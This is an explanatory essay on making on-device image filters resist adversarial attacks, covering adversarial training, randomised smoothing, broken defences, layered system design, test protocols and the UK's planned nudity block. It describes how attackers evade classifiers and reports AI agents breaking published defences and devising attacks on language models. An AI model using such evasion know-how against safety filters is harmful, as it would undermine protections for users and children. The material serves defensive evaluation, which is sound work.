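A vendor that requires the same filter on millions of phones has good reason to want a classifier that withstands deliberate attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published defences either train the classifier on altered pictures, clean each picture before classifying it, or use a second classifier to reject pictures that seem altered. Training on altered pictures has the best record against attackers who know about the defence, but it works much better for large networks than for ones that fit comfortably on a phone.

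### Training on the worst case

The usual form of adversarial training comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights *θ* to reduce the average loss *L*, a number that is high when the network *f* gives a picture *x* a label other than the correct one, *y*. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the worst altered copy of each picture:

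min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], where |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

The training program alternates between the two halves of this formula. It first searches for the change *δ*, within the limit *ε*, that most increases the loss on a picture. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered copy. Danskin's theorem justifies the second step for smooth functions by showing that, if the search has found the worst change, an adjustment that reduces the loss on that copy also reduces the worst-case loss.

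The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how adversarial training affects the weights. It had 150,528 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and gave a nude picture a *z* of 2.94, or a score of 95%. Ordinary training would change it little, because that score is already close to correct. Adversarial training uses the worst copy of the picture, which has a *z* of −2.96 and so counts as a serious mistake. If the program then finds a classifier that gives the original picture the same *z* but uses only 50,000 of the inputs, with weights of the same size, the worst one-step change lowers *z* by only 50,000 × 0.01/255, or about 1.96. The altered picture then has a *z* of 0.98, a score of about 73%, and the filter still flags it.

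However, the new classifier ignores two-thirds of the values in every picture, including some that would have helped it classify ordinary pictures. Deep networks have a similar tradeoff. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described help to classify ordinary pictures, so a network that doesn't use them loses some accuracy.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because its search for harmful changes to an image may miss the worst one. It is also slower than ordinary training. Developers commonly use a ten-step search, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

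### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with a standard suite of four attacks and lists lower figures when a better attack has produced them. The table gives the leading results on two of its collections of small pictures. It also gives the leading result on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, taken from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Collection | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
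|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training helps substantially. The undefended network described earlier had a robust accuracy of 0% on the first test, while the original 2017 method reaches 44.04% on the same leaderboard. But even at the record of 73.71%, the attacks succeeded on more than a quarter of the pictures. If the results for each picture are independent, a spammer willing to send any one of five pictures has about a 78% chance that at least one gets through.

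Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled, since Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which is not on the leaderboard, reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, but that required a network with a billion weights, trained on a billion images.

Bunzel also calculated how much ordinary accuracy these networks lose, which papers on robustness rarely report. He compared 184 robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. On ImageNet, where every comparison used the same design, it was 8.5 points. A filter that only has to distinguish nude from harmless pictures might lose less, but even an increase in its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5% would triple the number of false alarms.

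Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the record network for CIFAR-10, studied whether more computing power could close the gap. They trained their network on 500 million pictures, most of them computer-generated, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From a series of smaller experiments, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the network and the training set became. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. At the same speed, a single chip could perform 10²¹ operations in about four weeks, which any vendor of a phone filter could afford.

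The altered pictures themselves explain the limit near 90%, because some no longer showed the original object or clearly showed a different one. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered pictures that had fooled their network, and from the results they estimated that people would also get only about 90% of all the altered pictures right. On pictures this small, a change of 8/255 can apparently turn a horse into something else. A filter's vendor needn't worry about such cases, because the filter hasn't failed if it lets through a nude picture altered so much that nobody can see the nudity.

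### How much robustness fits on a phone?

Adversarial training doesn't increase the time a given network takes to check a picture, because all the extra work happens before the vendor ships the network. But the most robust networks are very large. The table compares four defended networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with the storage each would need if the vendor compressed its weights to 8 bits.

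| Network | Weights | Storage | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | over 316 million | over 316 MB | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 79 MB | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | about 11 MB | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 6 million | 6 MB | 84.36% | 41.44% |

Only the last two are close in size to the five-million-weight network described earlier, and the attacks fooled them on 41.5% and 58.6% of pictures. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, because the developers used different training methods and amounts of data. The 41.44% robust accuracy result dates from 2020, and a network of that size would probably do better with current methods. RobustBench also lists a compressed network with 57.14% robust accuracy, so compression doesn't necessarily destroy robustness.

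A vendor can also use more computation in training to make a smaller network equally robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that halving a network from the size that needs the least computation would require only about 10% more computation for the same result. The second network in the table has less than a third as many weights as the previous record holder and is slightly more robust. But the extra computation rises steeply as the network shrinks further, so these findings are no reason to expect the same robustness from five million weights.

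Battery use depends on how often the filter runs. If a small network takes 10 milliseconds per check and the filter checks the screen 550 times an hour, as HarmBlock did at launch, it uses 5.5 seconds of processor time an hour. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the 79-million-weight network would need about 87 seconds an hour, which a phone could probably manage. But it would be too slow to check live video at ten frames a second, because each check would take about 158 milliseconds and only 100 are available per frame.

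### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The phone makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each one, classifies them all and adopts the majority verdict. A small deliberate change makes little difference to a picture that already has heavy noise on it, so it can't shift the votes by much. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) gives the formula for the size of change that the verdict is certain to withstand:

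*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. *R* is the certified radius. The method measures the size of an alteration by squaring the change to each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

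Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and the classifier labels 95% of noisy copies as nude. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. Changing all 150,528 colour values by a single step of 1/255 produces a change of size √150,528/255, or about 1.52. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even the invisible change that defeated the linear classifier, though the smoothed filter might still withstand it.

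The phone also has to estimate *p* from the votes. If all *n* noisy copies get the same verdict, *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*) with 99.9% confidence. The table shows the largest radius this bound allows when *σ* is 0.25, and the time needed at 10 milliseconds per run.

| Runs per picture | Lower limit on *p* | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 10 seconds |
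| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 100 seconds |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 17 minutes |

These are the best cases, in which every vote is the same. At 550 checks an hour, 100 runs per picture would use about nine minutes of processor time every hour, and 1,000 runs would use more than 60 minutes. The method needs hardly any extra memory, because every run uses the same network.

More noise raises the maximum radius, which *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts at about 4*σ*. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, raising *σ* from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius for correctly classified pictures from 0.34 to 1.80, but accuracy fell because heavy noise hides what a picture shows.

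A vendor could calculate the certified radius for a set of test pictures in the laboratory and have the phone run only 11 noisy copies of each incoming picture. If *p*, the chance that a noisy copy gets the right verdict, is 95%, a majority of 11 is almost never wrong. But the guarantee only ensures that *p* stays above 50% after an alteration within that radius. An attacker could therefore push *p* down to 51% without breaking the guarantee. Nearly half of the 11-copy votes would then be wrong, and an attacker who holds the device could try again after a failure.

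### Cleaning, combining and varying

Blurring or recompressing a picture before classification takes little time and can remove faint alterations. If *T* is the cleaning step, the filter flags a picture when *s*(*T*(*x*)) > *t*. An attacker who doesn't know about *T* looks for a change that lowers *s*(*x* + *δ*), which the cleaning may well remove. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can target *s*(*T*(*x* + *δ*)) instead, so that the change is designed to survive the cleaning. Miao and colleagues used this method to make phishing pages whose changes survived Chrome's shrinking of the screenshot. Strong cleaning also removes details that the classifier needs.

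An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, in the hope that no single alteration will fool them all. But the average is also a score, so attackers can calculate changes that lower it. Networks trained on similar data also tend to share weaknesses. One ensemble on RobustBench combines an ordinary network with a robust one and has 95.23% ordinary accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. A robust network of the same design, used alone, has 93.25% and 70.69%. The ensemble seems to have gained about two points of ordinary accuracy and lost about 2.6 points of robust accuracy. A phone would also have to store and run both networks.

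A vendor could also give each phone a slightly different model. This would give the classifier something like a secret key, because a hostile sender could test pictures on their own model but not on the recipient's. The benefit depends on how often an alteration calculated on one model works on another. Huang, Hu and Chen measured a rate of 23% between public models and the apps built on them. At that rate, a picture sent to a million phones would get past the filter on 230,000 of them instead of all of them. The rate between variants of one filter could be much higher, since they would probably resemble each other more closely than those models did. Senders could also buy several phones and look for an alteration that works on all of them.

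Varying the model across devices doesn't help against device holders, who only need to fool the model on their own phone. The vendor also has to test every variant for false positives and explain why a child's tablet blocks a picture that the child's phone allows.

Detectors for pictures altered to fool a classifier have the same problem with false alarms as nudity filters. If one picture in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. False alarms could be even more frequent in practice, because people crop, recolour and add stickers to pictures all the time. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also search for a picture that gets past both the detector and the classifier. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detection methods this way in 2017.

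### Why did so many defences look strong and then fail?

These defences usually did well in their developers' tests, but the attacks used were not designed to defeat them. Such tests can be misleading. For example, if a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore fails on every picture, which makes the filter seem perfectly robust.

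Rounding gives a linear classifier no protection on average. The rounded values are a tenth of the range apart, which is 25.5 steps. If an attacker may move each value by up to 8 steps, and the values are evenly spread, about 31% of them are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. Each of those jumps by 25.5 steps, so the average shift is 8 steps, the same as without rounding. The weakness remains, but the standard test can't detect it. Carlini and colleagues name hidden or misleading gradients as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness.

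An adaptive evaluation tests a defence with an attack designed for it. Researchers have repeatedly used such attacks to defeat whole groups of published defences:

- Carlini and Wagner defeated ten in 2017.
- Anish Athalye and colleagues defeated eight in 2018, in a paper that blamed misleading gradients for a "false sense of security".
- Tramèr, who had also tested the ad blockers, and other colleagues defeated thirteen in 2020, even though some of the developers had tried to do adaptive evaluations themselves.
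- Francesco Croce and colleagues defeated nine in 2022.

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that have been broken. They add that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so the published record probably understates the number of failures.

The same thing has happened at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. MeanSparse, a technique that adds a step to a network, raised the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 record holder from 73.71% to 75.28% in the standard test. An attack that took the extra step into account reduced this to 73.10%, slightly worse than without MeanSparse. The 62.12% for ImageNet also comes from a network with MeanSparse and from the standard test alone, so it may be a little too high. Further down the leaderboard are two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, with robust accuracies of 0.28% and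 0.26%.

Adaptive evaluation used to require an expert's time for each defence, but AI agents are starting to do the work. AutoAdvExBench measures how many published image defences an agent can break without help, given the defence's code. A defence counts as broken if the agent's altered pictures cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its usual level. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the July version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and several agents together broke 37%. On simplified versions written as exercises for students, the scores were 79% and 87%.

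These seem to be the latest published scores, and AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the current figure is probably much higher. Many of the agents' failures in 2025 also had little to do with the strength of the defences. In March, no agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated software library, largely because the agents kept calling functions missing from the old version. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. On the other hand, the researchers sometimes simplified a defence to get it running, and they caution that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove the original defence is broken.

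AI agents can also devise new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents found attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A vendor could use such agents to test a filter before release, and should assume that attackers will use them afterwards.

### Tests on unsafe images

Most of this research uses pictures of animals and vehicles, so it applies only indirectly to nudity filters. In *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) tested five nudity detectors on 50 sexually explicit pictures. They altered each picture in three ways, and four of the researchers agreed that all the altered pictures were still explicit. The last column shows the result for the most effective alteration against each detector.

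| Detector | Caught, unaltered | Caught, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 80% | 4% |
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 84% | 4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 90% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure | 96% | 68% |
| Google SafeSearch | 90% | 76% |

The researchers calculated the alterations on a general-purpose network, not on the detectors. An attacker with a copy of a detector could probably make more effective alterations, so the relatively good results for Google and Microsoft are weak evidence of how well an on-device model would resist attack. The detectors may also have changed since 2023.

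Bethany and colleagues then built a defence, UGuard, which combines adversarial training with cleaning. It separates the fine detail in a picture from the broad shapes, rebuilds the detail from patterns found in unaltered pictures, and passes the result to a classifier trained on altered ones. An ordinary classifier caught 93.33% of unaltered explicit pictures but none after the standard suite of attacks. UGuard caught 90.06% of the unaltered pictures and 84.11% after the attacks.

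UGuard would be a major advance if those figures held up, but its evaluation has the weakness that undid many earlier defences. The researchers describe no attack designed to survive the rebuilding step, and they left that step's vulnerabilities to future work. They presented the standard suite as an attack unknown to UGuard, although it includes improved versions of an attack UGuard had trained on. They acknowledge that they can claim protection only against known attacks.

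The paper's headline figure is that UGuard neutralised 91.47% of altered unsafe images found online. The test used 1,020 images that UGuard's classifier had already detected, and 91.47% is the share in which the software then covered the unsafe part. The figure therefore does not measure how many unsafe images the classifier detects. The paper also gives no evidence that anyone had altered these images to evade a filter.

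UGuard would also be demanding to run on a phone, because it rebuilds each picture once for each of three kinds of unsafe content and runs a separate classifier on each result. The researchers designed it for social media companies, whose servers could handle this more easily.

### Does resistance to tiny changes help against larger ones?

Standard tests limit how much an image can be changed, and the crops, overlays and colour changes that a nudity filter must also handle go far beyond those limits. Robustness falls quickly as the limit rises. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.0% at the smallest of four limits to 33.3%, 22.3% and 11.5% at the larger ones.

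Robustness also depends on how the attacker changes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) compares networks trained to withstand small changes to every colour value. One with 28.6 million weights had a robust accuracy of 44.4% against such changes, but only 21.8% when the attacker could concentrate the changes in a few places. In that test, the total change could be no larger than turning 75 colour values from zero to full brightness. The billion-weight network beat earlier networks by about 13 points against concentrated changes, but it is far too large for a phone filter.

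Covering part of a picture is a much larger change still. If a sender covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels and each of its 7,500 colour values changes by half the full range, the change measures about 43 on the scale used for randomised smoothing. That is roughly 100 times the certified radius of 0.41 in the earlier example, though the square covers only 5% of the picture. Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network worse at recognising crudely altered pictures.

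These defences are therefore more useful against phishers, who can't change a page's appearance as freely, than against people who send unsolicited nude pictures. A vendor of nudity filters with a limited budget would probably gain more by training on crops, overlays and colour changes, and should check that any adversarial training doesn't undo those gains.

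## What should a defender assume, and how should the system be built?

Better training makes a phone-sized classifier harder to fool, but attackers can still find pictures it gets wrong, so the vendor has to design the rest of the system to handle those errors. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to work out what would happen to the whole system if the model's error rate suddenly rose. It adds that they need a way to detect the rise without relying on the model.

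### Six working assumptions

| Assumption | Reason | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has a copy of the model | Every phone stores one, and researchers have extracted many, including SafetyCore's | Good protection can delay extraction |
| The attacker can test any number of pictures unseen | The tests run on the attacker's own phone | This doesn't apply to a second check on a server |
| A picture that gets past one phone gets past every phone with the same version | All those phones run the same calculation | Apps may resize or recompress the picture differently |
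| Attackers can cause false negatives and false positives | The same search works in both directions | A false alarm harms someone only if the picture reaches that person's phone |
| The device holder may control the software around the model | Owners can alter apps and, with enough skill, the operating system | Most owners lack the skill, and a hostile sender can't do this to someone else's phone |
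| Recall under attack is no higher than measured recall | An attacker who finds no helpful change can send the original picture | Many senders won't attack at all |

Assuming that the attacker has the model would be pessimistic for a filter on a server. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong, and write that researchers study these attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. For a filter on a phone, the assumption is close to what normally happens. The NCSC nevertheless recommends telling adversaries as little as possible, for example about which public model the filter is built on.

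A filter with 93% recall on ordinary nude test pictures will catch at most 93% of the nude pictures sent by people trying to get past it, provided the test pictures resemble what those people would send. Attackers can also raise the false-positive rate above the measured figure, but they can't lower it.

### Checks in sequence and in parallel

A vendor can combine two checks so that an item must fail both before the system acts. Chrome does this when an on-device model passes a suspicious page to Google's servers. If the first check has recall *r*₁ and the second recognises a share *r*₂ of the unwanted items it receives, then

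recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

If each check detects 90% of the phishing pages it receives, and the system warns only when the second confirms the first, overall recall is 81%. The second check lowers recall but greatly improves precision. Suppose 20 of 10,000 pages are phishing pages and the first check wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 phishing pages and 499 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. If the second check wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless pages it receives, about 16 phishing pages and 5 harmless ones remain, and about 76% of the warnings are correct.

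In this arrangement, the system can catch only the pages that the first check flags. If an attacker reduces *r*₁ to 0.05, the system catches at most 5% of the altered pages, even if the second check is perfect.

Alternatively, the system can act when either of two signals is suspicious. If the signals are independent,

recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

If an attack reduces the classifier's detection rate to 5% and a second, independent signal detects 60% of harmful pages, flagging a page when either one detects it catches 1 − 0.95 × 0.4, or 62%, of harmful pages. This also produces more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pages and the second signal 2%, together they flag about 2.5%, or roughly 250 of the 9,980 harmless pages, compared with 50 for the classifier alone.

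With these two rates, the combined recall lies between 0.60 and 0.65 however much the signals overlap. Their independence therefore matters far less than whether the second signal's recall stays at 0.6 once attackers know about it, so the vendor should choose a signal that attackers can't change as easily as pixels.

The NCSC describes layers of this kind as a common design, and suggests simple "if-then" rules outside the model. For example, a messaging app could hide every picture sent by a stranger until the recipient accepts the sender. Altering the picture would not defeat that rule, because the rule doesn't depend on what the picture shows. It would also hide harmless pictures sent by strangers, which is tolerable for someone who receives two a month but not for someone who sells furniture online.

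### Signals that are harder to change

A spammer can alter a picture in seconds but can't quickly build up a year of ordinary conversation with the recipient. The recipient's phone can check whether the two have exchanged messages before, without sharing the result. The messaging company may have more useful information, for example that an account has written to 500 strangers today. End-to-end encryption stops the company from reading those messages but not necessarily from counting them, although some services also hide who is writing to whom. Sender history is little help against a hacked account, or against an adult who has spent weeks gaining a child's trust.

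The service can also raise the cost of losing an account. If an account costs $1 to open and the service closes it after 50 unwanted messages, the spammer pays an extra 2 cents per message. That would triple the one-cent cost per message in the earlier example. This works even when messages are encrypted, because the company manages the accounts. If the company instead makes accounts harder to open by demanding an identity document, it would reduce privacy and exclude people who need to stay anonymous. Neither measure would stop teenagers from exchanging pictures through accounts they already have.

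Phishing and advertising pictures usually have to lead the victim somewhere, so the phone can also check the link or QR code. It can compare the address with a downloaded list of dangerous sites without revealing the address to anyone, but the list will miss new sites. Asking a server about every address would catch more, but would reveal to the server's operator which sites people visit. In an encrypted chat, the company running the service can't read the link, so the phone must check it.

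User reports are compatible with encryption because the recipient already has the readable picture and can choose to pass it on. Apple's reporting option in iOS 27 works this way. If the app forwarded flagged pictures automatically, the company would be reading private messages. If 1% of recipients report an unwanted picture, a sender who reaches 300 people has a 95% chance of being reported at least once, but one who targets a single child may never be reported. People can also file false reports to silence somebody, so a service should require reports from several unconnected accounts before closing someone's account.

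### Updates and random samples

Once the vendor learns of a successful attack, it has to replace the model on every phone. If half of the phones with the old model update every three days, one in eight still has it after nine days. With 10 million phones, that leaves 1.25 million exposed.

Testing slows this down further. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends treating a major update as a new model and repeating the security tests. One reason, according to the NCSC, is that retraining can make a model lose correct behaviour. To respond faster, a vendor could first send phones the fingerprints of the altered pictures now in circulation, which would stop those copies while it prepares the new model. The vendor should also be able to return phones to the previous version in case the new one blocks too much.

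Since the vendor can't collect private photographs, it can retrain only on the missed pictures that people choose to report and those its own testers produce. Users have reason to worry about what an update adds. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others. If a phone vendor did this for its filter, outsiders couldn't tell from the hash what the model detects, but they could check that every phone had received the same file. That would make it harder to secretly give one country or person a different filter.

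To find attacks that nobody reports, a system can send a random share *q* of the items that pass the first check to the second one anyway. Recall then becomes

*r*₂ × (*r*₁ + *q*(1 − *r*₁))

With *r*₁ at 0.05, *r*₂ at 0.9 and *q* at 1%, recall rises only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The sample is more useful for alerting the vendor to an altered page, which the vendor can then block for everybody. If 100 copies of the page get past the first check, the second check has about a 60% chance of receiving and recognising at least one. With 500 copies, the chance is about 99%.

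Chrome could do this with pages from users who consent. Encryption and the vendors' privacy promises rule it out for private photographs. While charging, the phone could instead run a larger model on a few pictures and, with the owner's consent, report only how often its results differed from the smaller model's. Attackers could extract the larger model too, but they would have to fool both models.

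### When the model is missing or altered

ETSI requires developers to design AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. For a filter, that means deciding in advance what the phone does when it gets no verdict, as with Android's "unclassified" result.

If the phone lets a picture through when classification fails, an attacker only needs to make the classifier crash or run out of time. If the phone blocks the picture instead, ordinary faults will block harmless pictures. For example, if classification fails for one picture in 1,000, a phone that handles 100 pictures a day will block about three harmless ones a month, which is annoying but bearable if the phone tries again. A sensible order for a security gate is to hold the picture, retry with more time, fall back on the last working model, and then ask someone with authority to decide. An advisory filter can display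 the picture behind a notice that the check failed.

Phones can also check the vendor's digital signature on the model, though a skilled device holder may disable that check. A messaging service could also require the phone's hardware to prove that nobody has altered the operating system. This is compatible with encryption because the proof needn't contain any messages. But the requirement would reveal some information about the owner's device to the service, and could shut out people who run a different operating system for legitimate reasons.

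Some official advice fits servers better than phones. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and the NCSC suggests checking logs for unusually frequent queries and slowing them down. On a phone, a detailed log of a nudity filter's activity would be a record of the owner's intimate pictures. The filter should therefore keep only the data needed to diagnose faults, such as error codes and daily totals, and keep it on the device. This means giving up much of the monitoring that both organisations recommend.

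### How certain must the filter be before it acts?

Acting on a flag makes sense when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged picture is in fact unwanted, *B* the benefit of acting correctly and *H* the harm of acting wrongly. The system should act if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The table applies this to four actions with invented values for harm and benefit.

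| Action | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Precision needed | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 5% | The user |
| Blur that the user can lift | 2 | 20 | 9% | The user |
| Block | 30 | 20 | 60% | Another person with authority to override it |
| Report to a third party | 2,000 | 100 | 95% | A reviewer beforehand, or an appeal afterwards |

HarmBlock's precision, estimated earlier at about 26%, is high enough here to justify a blur but not a block. But if preventing one nude picture of a child were worth 100 units instead of 20, a block would need a precision of only 23%. People who agree about a filter's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether it should block.

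The formula also assumes that flags arise from ordinary use. An attacker can design a harmless picture that scores 0.999, so a very high score doesn't prove that a flag is correct. A user can dismiss a false warning, but a false report can do lasting damage before anyone corrects it, so a system should never report someone based only on an on-device score. Before reporting, it needs at least one check that the attacker can't test against on their own device, and a person must review the evidence. That person must be able to see the picture, so an encrypted service can't report anyone unless it makes an exception to its privacy promise or relies on the recipient to share the picture.

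### A test protocol

Because so many published defences have failed, Vassilev and colleagues call for developers to test new ones against strong adaptive attacks. ETSI requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The NCSC recommends regular red teaming during development, in which testers act as the adversary.

None of these documents sets a pass mark, so a filter could meet ETSI's requirement for testing and still miss most altered pictures. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the NCSC has since written that protections specific to machine learning are often not yet mature or widely deployed. Published results therefore matter more than a claim that a product follows the guidance.

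A test of an on-device image filter could proceed as follows:

1. The testers use complete phones with the app, operating system and model that customers will get, since resizing and recompression affect the result.
2. They measure recall and the false-positive rate separately on unaltered pictures, including beach, medical and art photographs. They also compare results for different groups of people, because Vassilev and colleagues warn that making a model more robust can make it less fair.
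3. They apply crude alterations, including combinations and kinds that the developer didn't train on. For each picture they make up to 1,000 attempts and record whether any succeeded after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
4. Specialists receive the model and a full description of its defences, and design attacks for that particular system.
5. The same specialists try to make harmless pictures set off the filter, and to make one person's picture block another's.
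6. Another team tries to remove, replace, overload or interrupt the filter, and records what the phone does each time.
7. People who don't know the filter's verdicts check that altered pictures still show what the originals showed.
8. The vendor publishes the results and repeats the tests after every major update.

The published results should state the model version, the number of pictures and the effort spent on attacks. A buyer would learn far more from a result such as "Of 3,000 nude pictures, 4% got through unaltered and 38% within 100 attempts" than from "95% accurate". ETSI also requires operators to tell users about a system's limitations and likely failures. The vendor can meet that duty without releasing the altered pictures or explaining how to make them. It can also give outside researchers a private way to report new altered pictures.

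Testers need a large sample to show that false alarms are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless pictures, they need about 3,000 harmless pictures with no false alarms. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Many similar pictures from a few people would be weaker evidence than the same number of varied pictures, since the filter might get them all right or all wrong together.

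A filter for children is harder to test because ordinary testers can't lawfully collect nude pictures of children. They can use pictures of consenting adults for most of the work, and a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation can run a limited check on illegal material. Evasion tests on pictures of adults may not predict exactly how the filter performs on pictures of children, so the vendor should publish the two sets of results separately.

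### Is a filter that people can beat still worth having?

Much unwanted material comes from people who make no effort to disguise it. Someone who sends a nude picture on impulse doesn't first study the recipient's phone, and a child who comes across pornography by accident isn't attacking anything. If a share *a* of unwanted pictures comes from people who do try to get past the filter, overall recall is

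(1 − *a*)*r* + *ar*′

where *r* is recall on ordinary pictures and *r*′ is recall on altered ones. With *r* at 93% and *r*′ at only 5%, the filter still catches about 89% of all unwanted pictures when *a* is 5%. When half of them come from people who try, it catches 49%.

Age checks on pornography sites are comparable, since determined teenagers can get around those too. According to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 8% of children who go online try to access pornography, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. Of their visits, 87% lasted under 30 seconds and 65% under 10 seconds. Ofcom concludes that the checks are an effective deterrent, which seems plausible for many of these children. But a short visit may also mean that the child moved on to another site, and the other half of those who tried reached at least one site without a check.

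This is a good argument for filters that warn or blur. A teenager who has to stop and confirm before sending a picture may change their mind, even if the filter couldn't withstand an attack. An imperfect filter is enough when most senders are careless, the user can correct mistakes, and nobody assumes a picture is safe just because it passed.

The argument is weaker if one person can package an attack for others to use. An app that disguises pictures automatically would let careless senders evade the filter as easily as skilled ones, and *a* could rise from 5% to 50%. The argument also applies poorly to a child whose groomer is patient and technically able, because the filter can work well on average across all senders and still fail in the most dangerous cases. Parents who believe that a phone has "zero loopholes" may also supervise less.

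### A nudity block on children's phones

Britain's planned nudity block would have to handle careless senders, determined adults and the children themselves with the same on-device models. It can't rely on a server to correct false alarms, as Chrome does, because the pictures stay on the phone. A larger second model on the phone could reduce false alarms, but attackers would have a copy of that too.

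The best response depends on how the picture reaches the phone:

| Route | Who may try to get past the filter | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a stranger | The sender | Hide every picture until the child accepts the sender, then apply the classifier |
| Picture from a known contact | The sender, or both people | Block for younger children; blur, pause and offer help for teenagers |
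| Picture the child is about to send | The child, perhaps under pressure | Pause and offer help; block only above a high threshold |
| Live camera | The child, perhaps under pressure | Block only when several frames agree, with a quick way to correct mistakes |
| Other apps and websites | The site or the child | Use lists of known sites and checks within apps as well as the classifier |

This is more lenient than the government's plan to block nude images for everyone under 18. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary said the government would also add a second layer by requiring the apps that children use to stop them accessing or sharing nudity. That would help if the apps used different models or signals. If every app called the phone's own classifier, a picture that got past it in one app would get past it in all of them.

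A hard block will often catch harmless pictures. At the 0.54% false-positive rate on SafeToNet's benchmark, a child who handles 50 harmless pictures a day would lose one about every four days. Someone has to be able to restore it quickly. But the government's principles allow nude images only after an adult has verified their age, and the phone can't distinguish a parent restoring a beach photograph from one unlocking a nude picture. A law that let parents override the block on a single picture would create a way around it, but forbidding overrides would leave harmless pictures blocked. Allowing the override and keeping a record of it on the phone seems better, except where the parent is the abuser. A picture for a doctor would need a separate exception, perhaps through a medical app that sends it straight to the clinic without saving it.

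People would try to defeat the age check too. MacRumors' *UK Wants All iPhones to Block Explicit Images Unless You Prove Age* (2025) reported that officials had biometric checks or official identity documents in mind. Such checks already attract fraud, even without millions of teenagers motivated to get past them. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American service that verifies identity by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some with masks and deepfakes. If one child in ten got past the age check, the filter would protect at most nine in ten, however good the classifier was.

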